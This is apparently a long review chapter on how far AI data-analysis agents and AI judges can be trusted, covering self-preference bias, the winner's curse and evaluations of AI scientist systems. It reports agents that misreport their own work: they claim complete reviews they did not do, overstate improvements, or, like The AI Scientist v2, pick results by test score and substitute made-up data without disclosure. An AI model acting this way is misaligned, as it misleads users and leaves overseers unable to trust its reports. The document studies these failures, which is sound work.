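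### Finding a problem and carrying on

Sometimes an agent finds a problem but continues as if it hadn't. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, where the rules about when to stop are unusually clear. For example, a factory might want to know how reliably a process makes parts of the right size. The usual measure makes sense only if the process is stable, so the analyst has to check stability first. If that check fails, the analyst should investigate the cause instead of calculating the measure.

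Each case in which the agent should stop or change course was paired with one in which the data passed the check and the agent should continue. Without these pairs, an agent that always stopped would look very careful. Across 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

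Many of these errors began with a wrong or missing check. But in 272 cases, the agent reported the correct value for a check that should have made it stop or change course. It still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failed check appears in the record before the analysis it ruled out, so the agent already had evidence of the problem when it ran the analysis.

The automatic scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses the result. A careful analyst might run the calculation out of curiosity and then ignore it. Peng and colleagues therefore asked quality-control experts to review a sample of reports without knowing which model had written them. Based on the experts' judgements, reports relied on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31%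 to 61%). That rate is much lower than the automatic score suggests, but a user would still be misled in about half of these cases.

Agents may carry on because they treat an unfinished analysis as a failure. To test this, Peng and colleagues told them that a justified stop would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy when it should stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy when it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. Most other models improved much less, and 12 of the 13 stayed below 50%. So pressure to finish explains much of GPT-6 Astra's failure to stop or change course, but much less of the other models' failure to do so.

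Clearer instructions may help more in some fields. In a smaller set of genetics tasks, where the instructions described the checks and how to act on the results, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 cases. Peng and colleagues caution that these tasks differed from the industrial ones in several ways. Nine of the ten errors still came after the agent had correctly calculated a result that meant it should stop.

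### What agents report about their own checking

The biologist will probably read the agent's final message first, and in it the agent may report that it inspected all 60 outlines. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such statements by coding agents are true. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file it was supposed to review. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response was misleading, either because it claimed a complete review or because it didn't mention that some files were left unread.

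Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. A record of which files the agent opened would reveal an incomplete review more reliably than asking the agent whether it had been thorough.

Agents also overstate what their experiments have achieved. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 119 research runs on tasks such as designing chips and training language models. The logged results supported only 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed. An agent that believes a false improvement is real may build its next experiment on it.

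Agents may also be able to judge whether their conclusions would hold if they had made slightly different choices. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 datasets repeatedly, with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an extra irrelevant column. A supervising agent then read each analysis and its code, and estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a more positive answer than the one it had read.

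The estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the data so that no real relationship remained. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, which suggests that the agent was hedging. The question is hard to answer from a single analysis, and an expert might not do much better, but the agent could have run some of the other analyses to find out.

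The analysis agent also made a more basic error on the shuffled data. It sometimes reported a strong relationship where none could exist, because it either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

### How people revise their confidence

People are overconfident too, but they seem to judge their performance better after doing a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared people with four chatbots on tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. Both groups overestimated their scores beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. Someone who had expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically guess about 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of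 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

Those were older chatbots without an agent's tools, so the comparison is only a rough guide to current systems. Agents can also read the record of their own run, which may partly make up for poor introspection. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked newer agents how long they had taken to finish a task. The agents' answers depended largely on the record. When the researchers removed clues about time from it, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1.

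People have trouble noticing a mistake when nothing in front of them signals it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work contained silent defects. In 43 tasks, the person missed the defect and gave a valid confidence rating, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Showing people more complete results for their first round of work did not clearly improve how well their confidence matched their success in the second.

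## Whether a second AI judge catches the errors

Suppose the biologist sends the agent's cell counts to a second AI, which reads the code, looks at a few outlines and approves the work. The counts are still wrong, because the smoothing merged touching cells. The judge may have been too lenient because it is the same model as the agent. Or it may have lacked the knowledge that heavy smoothing merges cells, in which case it would have approved the same analysis from any source.

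These explanations call for different remedies. If the judge is biased towards its own work, the biologist should use another company's model, or at least not tell the judge which model did the analysis. But if the judge lacks the knowledge to detect the error, another company's model may lack it too. She would then do better to give the judge something to compare the counts with, such as an expert's counts for a few of the images.

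### Measuring self-preference

A good model's answers are often better than the alternatives, so it should often pick its own when judging two answers to the same question. Counting how often it does so is therefore not enough to show whether it is biased toward its own work.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a judge's own answer is better on 60 and its rival's is better on 40. The judge votes for itself on 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, which makes 70 votes instead of the correct 60. Its apparent bias of 10 points is the 16 votes it wrongly gave itself minus the 6 it wrongly gave its rival. Only the 16 could be favouritism. Researchers therefore now often look just at the questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and in this example the judge votes for itself on 40% of those.

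Even that 40% may have little to do with favouritism. The judge did badly on these questions, so it probably doesn't understand them well, and it might have voted for a bad answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the rival's. They then calculate:

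self-preference = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

If the judge in the example votes for other models' worse answers 38% of the time, its self-preference is only 2 points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control when they repeated the experiments of four earlier studies. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. GPT-4, for example, was bad at telling which news summary was better, but it didn't favor its own. It chose its own worse summaries nearly half the time, and other models' worse summaries even more often.

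Some models favoured themselves, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the self-preference of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest. About half of the original findings remained statistically significant. Most of the models tested are now old, and if self-preference grows with capability, the low average could understate the problem in current models.

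Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiments show how easily a difference in quality can look like favouritism. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher, by 19 points. GPT's fixes had worked more often in the main experiment, which justifies some of this lead. If both models favoured their own work equally, the figures would imply a self-preference of only about two points each, on top of a shared 21-point preference for GPT's fixes. The judge was overconfident in every pairing of judge and author, so swapping the judges wouldn't have solved the problem.

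### How much favouritism remains

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gives stronger evidence of favouritism. In the study, 12 models judged whether pieces of work met specific requirements, such as passing a software test. A program could check the right answer, so it was not a matter of taste.

Looking only at requirements that the work failed, the researchers measured how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided each judge's rate for its own work by its rate for unrelated models' work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had 6 and GPT-5 had 20. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

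GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because it seldom passed another model's failure, which makes the divisor small. It gave the right verdict on 97% of the software tests. A strong programmer's failures may also be harder to spot than a weak one's. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how often all 12 judges were right about them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, while GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1, which is indistinguishable from no self-preference. GPT-oss-120B's ratio stayed high among easier problems.

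Grouping by average difficulty can't remove another possible cause. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem and writes code that solves the wrong one, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges that code, and find nothing wrong. It would then pass its own failures more often than other models' failures without favouring itself. The other 11 judges might find the problem easy, so its average difficulty wouldn't show that it was hard for GPT-5.

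Roytburg and colleagues came closer to ruling this out. In one check, they compared the judge's wrong answers only with identical wrong answers from other models, and the results were similar to those of the main analysis, though less precise. For the biologist, a fresh instance of the same model is a poor choice of judge whatever the cause. But if the cause is a shared misreading, hiding the author's name won't help, and neither will using a different model that misreads the problem in the same way.

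A judge might also recognise its own writing style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility with a task that involved no writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. They then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

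Seven of the ten models gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges differed a lot, so a few may still have favoured their own selections.

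The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to the rest. All ten judges scored the self-labelled selections higher, and the true author made almost no difference. When an agent reviews its work within the same run, its context always identifies the work as its own, so it may be prone to this bias even if a blind judge isn't. Choosing story ingredients is very different from analysing data, but removing the author's name is easy.

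### What judges miss without a reference

Zhang and Branson's experiment with mouse-brain recordings allows a direct comparison of the two remedies. They had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each convert eight datasets three times, for 48 conversions in total. Two experts independently rated the same 1,236 decisions from these conversions, such as which neurons to keep and how to handle missing values. The first expert rated 159 of the decisions "incorrect" or "concerning", about three per conversion. The comparison below treats those 159 as the mistakes.

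Claude and Codex then acted as judges and rated the same decisions. In one version of the test, they had only the published paper, its code and a description of the task, which is all a user would normally have. In the other, they also had a solution the researchers wrote by hand, with notes on the decisions behind it.

Without the reference solution, the judges' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at only about 0.25, compared with 0.607 between the two experts. With the solution, the correlation rose to about 0.5. The table shows how well each judge found the 159 mistakes and how often it objected to the 1,077 decisions the first expert had accepted.

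| Judge | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Objections that were right | Mistakes among approved decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second expert | 95 (60%) | 59 | 62% | 5.9% |
| Claude, no reference | 45 (28%) | 87 | 34% | 10.3% |
| Codex, no reference | 89 (56%) | 234 | 28% | 7.7% |
| Claude, with reference | 114 (72%) | 219 | 34% | 5.0% |
| Codex, with reference | 137 (86%) | 332 | 29% | 2.9% |

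The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on an approval. Of the decisions Claude approved without a reference, 10.3% were mistakes, compared with about 12.9% of all decisions, so its approval was only weak evidence that a decision was sound. Its objections were more informative, since about a third of them were right.

The second expert caught only 60% of the mistakes, so it is unreasonable to expect an AI judge to catch them all. Without a reference, Codex caught close to 60% too, but it raised four times as many false alarms as the expert. Per conversion, it found about two of the three mistakes and also objected to about five acceptable decisions. A scientist would have to investigate all seven objections to find the two real mistakes, and would still miss the third.

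One of Codex's mistakes shows why a second AI judge might struggle to catch errors. The reference solution for one dataset kept all of the roughly 4.1 million neurons so that later users could make their own selections, while Codex's three conversions kept between 2.5% and 8.7% of them. The original paper also used selected neurons for some of its analyses, so a judge checking the conversions against the paper could find a precedent for leaving most neurons out. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to recognize that a selection made for one analysis was wrong for a general-purpose dataset.

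Using a judge from another company didn't help. Without a reference, Claude caught 29% of the mistakes in its own conversions and 28% of those in Codex's. Codex caught 60% of the mistakes in its own conversions and 53% of those in Claude's, whereas favouritism would have led it to catch fewer of its own. With the reference, Claude caught 79% of its own mistakes and 62% of Codex's, while Codex caught 85% of its own and 87% of Claude's.

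The judges in this experiment failed mainly because they lacked knowledge. Without a reference, Claude's success rate changed by only about one percentage point depending on whose work it judged, but giving it the reference raised the rate from 28% to 72%. The agents in this part of the study used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may know more. But even Claude Opus 5.5 accepted most of the wrong work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

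### Why a known answer changes the job

AI judges look far more reliable when they have the right answer and only need to check whether the agent reached it. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested this with an analysis agent called LAMBDA and 153 questions about tables of data, each with a single correct number. A simple program first accepted the clear matches. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, then graded the rest. It had to find the agent's final answer in a long record of code, results and comments, and accept it if it was within 3% of the correct number.

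A person who read every record found that 72 of the agent's answers matched the correct number and 81 didn't. The automated grading accepted 70 of the 72 and none of the 81. With only 81 wrong answers to test, the true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about 4%. There was only one human reader, who could see the automated grades, but it's usually easy to tell whether two numbers are within 3% of each other.

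Most of the difficulty was in finding the answer in the agent's output. In one task, the agent correctly calculated a value of 4.4 but then wrote a numbered list of suggestions, which added irrelevant numbers. Zheng and Hsu therefore sent a follow-up message that asked for only the number. The grader recognised 25 of the 72 correct answers without these messages. A fixed program that searched for the answer using keywords from the question recognised 62 when the messages were used, so most of the grading didn't require a language model.

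A judge without the answer has a much harder job. If the biologist gives it an expert's counts of 100 and 70 cells, it can reject the agent's 80 and 65 without knowing anything about microscopy. Without those counts, the judge has to pick out the smoothing from dozens of other choices, realise that smoothing can merge cells, and work out whether that happened in these images. This takes much the same knowledge as doing the analysis correctly.

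This also limits the argument that checking is easier than producing. Two proposed factors are easy to check only because their product has to equal a known number, and the biologist has no such number for her images. So although people may call both AI judges, good results from graders that have the answers are no evidence that an AI reviewer can check new research.

Zhang and Branson's judges had a job somewhere in between. Their reference was a complete worked solution, but a valid solution could differ from it, so the judges had to decide whether each difference mattered. For example, Codex recorded one variable in seconds where the reference used minutes, which didn't affect the later analysis. Judges often treated superficial differences as errors, which helps explain why Claude's false alarms rose from 87 to 219 when it had the reference.

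A grader that sees only the final number will accept a right answer that came from a wrong method, such as a cell count in which errors from merged cells and specks of dust cancel out. Zheng and Hsu's grader rejected every wrong answer, but some of the 70 analyses behind the answers it accepted may still have been unsound.

### When several judges agree

Without a reference, the biologist might ask several judges and trust the work if they agree. Whether this helps depends on how good the judges are and on whether they make the same mistakes.

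Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of giving the right verdict, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote will be right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Majority voting can also catch fewer mistakes than a single judge if the judges are weak. Claude caught 28% of the mistakes when it had no reference. A majority of three independent judges of that quality would catch only about 19%, because most mistakes would get one objection or none. If a single objection were enough, the three would catch 63%, but they would also object to 22% of the acceptable decisions, compared with 8% for one judge.

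Real judges' errors overlap. With the reference, Claude missed 45 of the 159 mistakes and Codex missed 22. Zhang and Branson's counts imply that both judges missed 15 of the same mistakes, compared with about six if their misses had been unrelated. Their false alarms overlapped even more. Both judges objected to the same 191 acceptable decisions, compared with about 68 if their false alarms had been unrelated.

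Agreement between the two judges therefore added little evidence that a decision was a mistake. If their errors had been unrelated, about 59% of the decisions that both objected to would have been real mistakes. Only 36% were, barely better than the 34% for Claude alone. Some overlap in their errors is natural, because some decisions are harder to judge than others. The judges had also read the same reference solution, so they may have objected to the same harmless departures from it.

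The two judges' ratings were also more similar to each other than to either expert's. Their correlation was 0.726, nearly the same as the correlation between repeated runs of Codex (0.722), so asking Claude after Codex gave hardly more variety than asking Codex again.

Repeating the whole analysis has the same weakness. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse the records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They compared its work with a published analysis of the same data. In nine independent runs, the agent had to plan the analysis itself and carry it out.

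For one outcome, the published analysis included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs included 5,794. Wu and colleagues traced the difference in six of those seven to the same small error at the boundary of the inclusion rule, the kind that comes from writing "more than" instead of "at least". A majority vote would have chosen the wrong group of patients by seven to two. The model made this error in its code even though it gave the correct figure of 5,978 when the researchers asked it about the study in a separate session, without the data.

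In this case the error did little harm. One published estimate was that the rate at which patients reached good vision rose by 43% for every five extra letters they could read on an eye chart at the start. Five of the runs with too few eyes reported 7.5% per letter, which compounds to 44% for five letters. A boundary error could matter much more if the patients it left out were unusual.

Other runs shared a more serious error. In a detailed plan, Wu and colleagues told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, but the agent often included it anyway. In four of the eight completed runs, the estimated increase was between 22% and 26% instead of the published 43%. The other four were close to 43%, so anyone comparing all eight would at least have seen that something was wrong.

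The agent can also agree with a reference because both contain the same flaw. The published analysis assumed that the effect of each factor stayed constant over time, which wasn't true of several important ones. It also ignored that two eyes can belong to the same patient. The agent repeated both flaws, and none of its original runs tested whether the effects were constant. A judge using the published analysis as its reference would have had no reason to object. When Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for tests of the model's assumptions, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so requesting a specific check was more useful here than another general opinion would have been.

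Different models can also make the same mistake. When the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments agreed, they were right only 13% of the time. All three tended to predict success, so they could easily agree on a fix without any of them detecting its flaw.

Panels still have some value. Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of five judges from different model families on the simple instruction-following tasks. The panel was at least as accurate as each of its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and, to a lesser extent, from mixing families.

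Self-preference fell when the researchers removed the requirements on which the judges disagreed most. When two judges give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the biologist knows where to look. But both judges may miss the merged cells and approve her cell counts.

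## How picking the best-scoring method inflates its score

Most of the tests so far gave a judge one finished piece of work. But an agent usually makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is too high, even if each attempt was scored fairly.

The biologist's agent tried twenty settings on her 12 practice images and kept the best one, which scored 0.91. Some settings will have suited those 12 images unusually well by chance, which made them more likely to win. On new images the winner would keep only its real advantages, so it would probably score below 0.91.

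### How far the winner's score exceeds its quality

A method's true quality is the average score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar images. Its measured score is this plus an error that depends on which images happened to be in the practice set.

Suppose an agent can choose among many methods whose true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 78 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. Each method's measured score is its true quality plus an error, which is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The errors are independent of quality and of each other. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, therefore add, so the measured scores have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.83.

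The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten methods therefore has an expected score of 78 + 1.54 × 2.83, or about 82.4. Half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so on average half of the winner's lead is real:

expected true quality = 78 + 4 / (4 + 4) × (measured score − 78)

This gives 80.2 for the best of ten. The table repeats the calculation for longer searches, with the overstatement worked out before rounding.

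| Methods tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Overstatement | Quality of the truly best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| 10 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 2.2 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 85.1 | 81.5 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| 1,000 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

Trying 100 methods instead of ten is worthwhile, because the agent ends up with a method that is about 1.4 points better. But the score it reports rises by 2.7 points, so the gap between the reported score and the method's true score grows by about 1.3 points.

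*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) studies agents that improve programs, and treats each score as true usefulness plus noise. Picking the best score therefore tends to overstate usefulness, which the paper calls the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The same thing happens when an agent chooses among statistical specifications.

The overstatement depends heavily on the noise. With four times as many practice images, the standard deviation of the errors would halve to 1. The score of the top-scoring of 100 methods would then exceed its true quality by 1.1 points instead of 3.5, and the agent would choose a better method, with a true quality of 82.5. If all 100 methods were equally good and the noise stayed at 2, the top-scoring method would still score about 83 with a true quality of 78.

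### When the methods resemble one another

The calculation assumes the errors are independent, but the agent tests every method on the same images. If those images are easy, all the scores go up together. This shared error can't affect which method wins, so it doesn't add to the selection effect. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the best score among 100 methods overstates that method's quality by an average of 1.1 points, the same as with independent errors and four times as many images.

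The shared error remains, though. In this example its standard deviation is 1.7 points, so the whole set of scores could easily be a couple of points too high or too low. Comparing the methods with each other would never reveal this.

Similar methods also tend to have similar quality, which makes the search less useful. Suppose the agent tries 100 settings of a single program. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the errors that differ between settings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring setting will appear 2.8 points better than the average setting, but only 0.6 points of that is real. Most of the apparent improvement from tuning a method's settings can therefore be error.

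Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a model of this kind with shared errors. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving school mathematics problems. When they simulated picking the best rewrite by its score on 16 test questions, its real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

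The formula predicted these percentages fairly well, but it was too optimistic in settings where a few rewrites were disastrous. Those rewrites widen the spread in quality, and in the formula a wider spread means that high scores are more likely to reflect real differences. But the disastrous rewrites are never picked, and the ones with a chance of being picked may be almost equally good.

### When the agent builds on its last winner

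An agent usually changes its current method and keeps the change if the score improves, rather than testing 100 methods side by side. This can mislead it even when it considers only one change. Suppose a change makes the method 2 points worse, and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases it will appear about 1 point better on average, and the agent will report progress even though the change made its method worse.

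In each round of Hu and Tang's experiments, the model wrote four rewrites of an instruction, and the program kept the best-scoring one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the program never used to choose rewrites.

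When the instruction was chosen using 16 questions, its final score exceeded its accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set didn't always lead to a better instruction, though. Real gains grew with the size of the set on the question-sorting task but not on the mathematics problems.

With 16 questions, the model predicted that changes accepted in the first round would overstate their gains by 9.0 points on average, close to the observed 9.1, although it missed by several points in individual settings. Once the program had replaced the original instruction, further changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 the model predicted. A likely reason is that luck had already raised the current instruction's score on those 16 questions, so a new instruction had to beat an inflated score. Reusing the same questions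 may therefore protect an agent from some bad changes, but it may also make the agent keep a method that was merely lucky.

Current research agents use larger models and usually more data, so their gaps may be much smaller. These agents compare their attempts on validation data. *FML-bench* (2026) measures the gap by taking the code with the best validation result and comparing its improvement on those data with its improvement on separate test data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap stays small in ordinary machine-learning research, even though repeated use of one validation set could in principle make it large.

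*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that enter past data-science competitions. In earlier experiments, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is a selection effect too, because the same test score determined both the choice of entry and the medal.

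Other researchers had seen performance get worse over long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their agent a more reliable score by using fixed data, hiding the answers from the agent and keeping a separate set for the final choice. With this scoring, its average competition ranking rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. They conclude that noisy scoring caused the earlier decline and that the agents hadn't memorised the data. This is good evidence that a long search can keep helping when the scores are reliable.

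### When the judge rewards the wrong thing

Using more images reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it doesn't remove a metric's consistent bias toward something other than quality. Merged cells would still have received high Dice scores with more practice images of the same kind. By trying twenty settings, the agent had twenty chances to find one that raised Dice while making the cell count less accurate.

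Suppose the score in the earlier example is instead true quality plus a bonus for smooth outlines. Quality still has a standard deviation of 2, while the bonus has a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality, because smoothing tends to merge cells. The scores have the same average and spread as before, so the best of 100 methods again scores about 85.1. But quality now falls by an average of a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. The winner's expected quality is 76.2, which is lower than that of a method chosen at random.

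I chose these numbers to make search harmful, which requires a strong conflict between quality and whatever else the judge favors. A milder preference would only make search less useful. In both cases, the score alone would look as good as it did when the errors were random.

An agent can also tailor its work to what its judge scores highly, as GenCellAgent does when it revises a segmentation using the judge's feedback. The system finds an online description of the structure it is segmenting and uses it both to guide the segmentation and to set the judge's criteria. If that description is wrong, both the segmentations and their scores can be wrong.

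Yu and colleagues compared the scores with expert outlines. Their measure was the number of pixels that both the system and the expert marked, divided by the number that either marked. The last column shows the result of choosing at random.

| | Mitochondria | Endoplasmic reticulum | Golgi | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 103 | 85 | 35 | |
| Correlation between score and true overlap | 0.388 | 0.359 | 0.309 | 0 |
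| Chose the best of five attempts | 38.8% | 32.9% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Chose one of the best three | 80.6% | 71.7% | 54.3% | 60% |

The scores contain some information about quality, at least for the first two structures. For the Golgi, the correlation wasn't statistically significant, and the judge chose one of the best three attempts slightly less often than expected by chance, though 35 images are too few to conclude much from that.

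These correlations may also overstate how well the judge works. They are calculated across different images, and an easy image could get both a good segmentation and a high score. That would raise the correlation even if the judge couldn't choose well among five attempts at the same image. Yu and colleagues warn that the score is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and prone to overconfidence.

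### What a better judge can add

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more favourable evidence. It covers 600 office tasks in areas such as finance and sales, where a fixed set of checks decides whether an output passes. A single attempt passed 22.3% of the time. When a judge chose among six attempts, the pass rate rose to 31.2%, and an improved judge raised it to 35.8%. Both judges saw the same six outputs, so the extra 4.6 points came entirely from better choices.

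The judge had improved without access to the correct answers or the benchmark's scores. Over several rounds on the same task, the system proposed changes to the judge's instructions and checks. A reviewing model then compared the old and new judges' findings on the same outputs, and the system adopted the new judge only if the reviewing model preferred it regardless of which judge's findings were shown first.

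In one task, two outputs had sent the same invoices, but one broke an instruction by listing sponsors it had not contacted. The original judge's choice depended on the order of the outputs. The improved judge checked the instruction and chose the correct output in either order.

This shows that a judge can be useful without having the right answer. But almost two thirds of the outputs the improved judge selected still failed. In some of those tasks, perhaps none of the six attempts would have passed. A user would still need another way to check whether the selected output was any good.

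The judge also made new mistakes. In a task about overdue invoices, it mistook a file's save time for the report's date and replaced a passing output with a failing one. In the full system, the judge also helped decide whether to keep changes to the agent's working instructions. Of the accepted changes whose outputs scored differently from those they were compared with, 156 produced better outputs and 45 produced worse ones.

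### Tests of two AI scientist systems

Some research systems choose among their results after seeing the test scores, so those scores are no longer an independent check. Luo and colleagues examined this problem in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

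The researchers took five candidate results from each of 20 projects. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates. Each percentage in the table comes from 200 trials.

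| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both systems' choices, but they had a much stronger effect on The AI Scientist v2. When the weakest candidate had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate about half the time. A careful researcher would have suspected an error in such a result.

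The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, under meaningless names. The system took 18% of its choices from the easiest level when it had no further information, and 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory instead chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

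To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test labels. They found no sign that The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory had done so. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made similar replacements in two runs. The systems' final papers didn't always mention the change.

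Luo and colleagues found no evidence that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 favored whichever of two equally valid measures of success made its results look better. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other would have made its results look better. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the requested measures in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

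An AI reviewer detected all four faults more easily when it had the logs and code. It spotted 32% of the cases in which a system had chosen its result after seeing the test scores when given only the paper, and 67% when given the logs and code, while its false alarm rate barely changed (25% and 27%). Its accuracy at detecting data leakage rose from 45.5% to 80%. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of these faults, which may have made them easier to find than faults that occurred naturally.

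Both research systems and the reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now dated. One of The AI Scientist v2's original models was already out of service by the time of the study, so Luo and colleagues replaced it with o3-mini. Newer models might be less likely to invent data. But the systems chose results by test score partly because their design showed those scores to the component that made the choice. A better model wouldn't change that by itself.

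### Gains that stay with the familiar tasks

A recent case comes from the brain-imaging tasks in NIBench. Zhong and colleagues let five models turn records of their earlier work on 28 tasks into written skills, or reusable instructions. For each model, they kept the version of the skills that scored highest on those tasks and then tested it on 28 others.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.726 to 0.976 on the familiar half of the benchmark but fell from 0.821 to 0.798 on the held-out half. The fall equals less than one task out of 28, so it could be chance, and the higher starting score on the held-out tasks left less room for improvement. Still, a gain of seven tasks on the familiar half brought no visible gain on the held-out half.

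Luck in choosing the best version probably explains only part of this. The skills may really have made the model better at the 28 familiar tasks by recording details that matter only there. Similarly, if the biologist's agent learned the quirks of one microscope, its score would be accurate only for images from that microscope.

Some skills carried over to the held-out tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.131 and gpt-oss gained 0.117. By the third round of rewriting, these gains had shrunk to 0.095 and about 0.010. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most on the familiar tasks but had the worst change in held-out score.

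## How defensible choices can decide the finding

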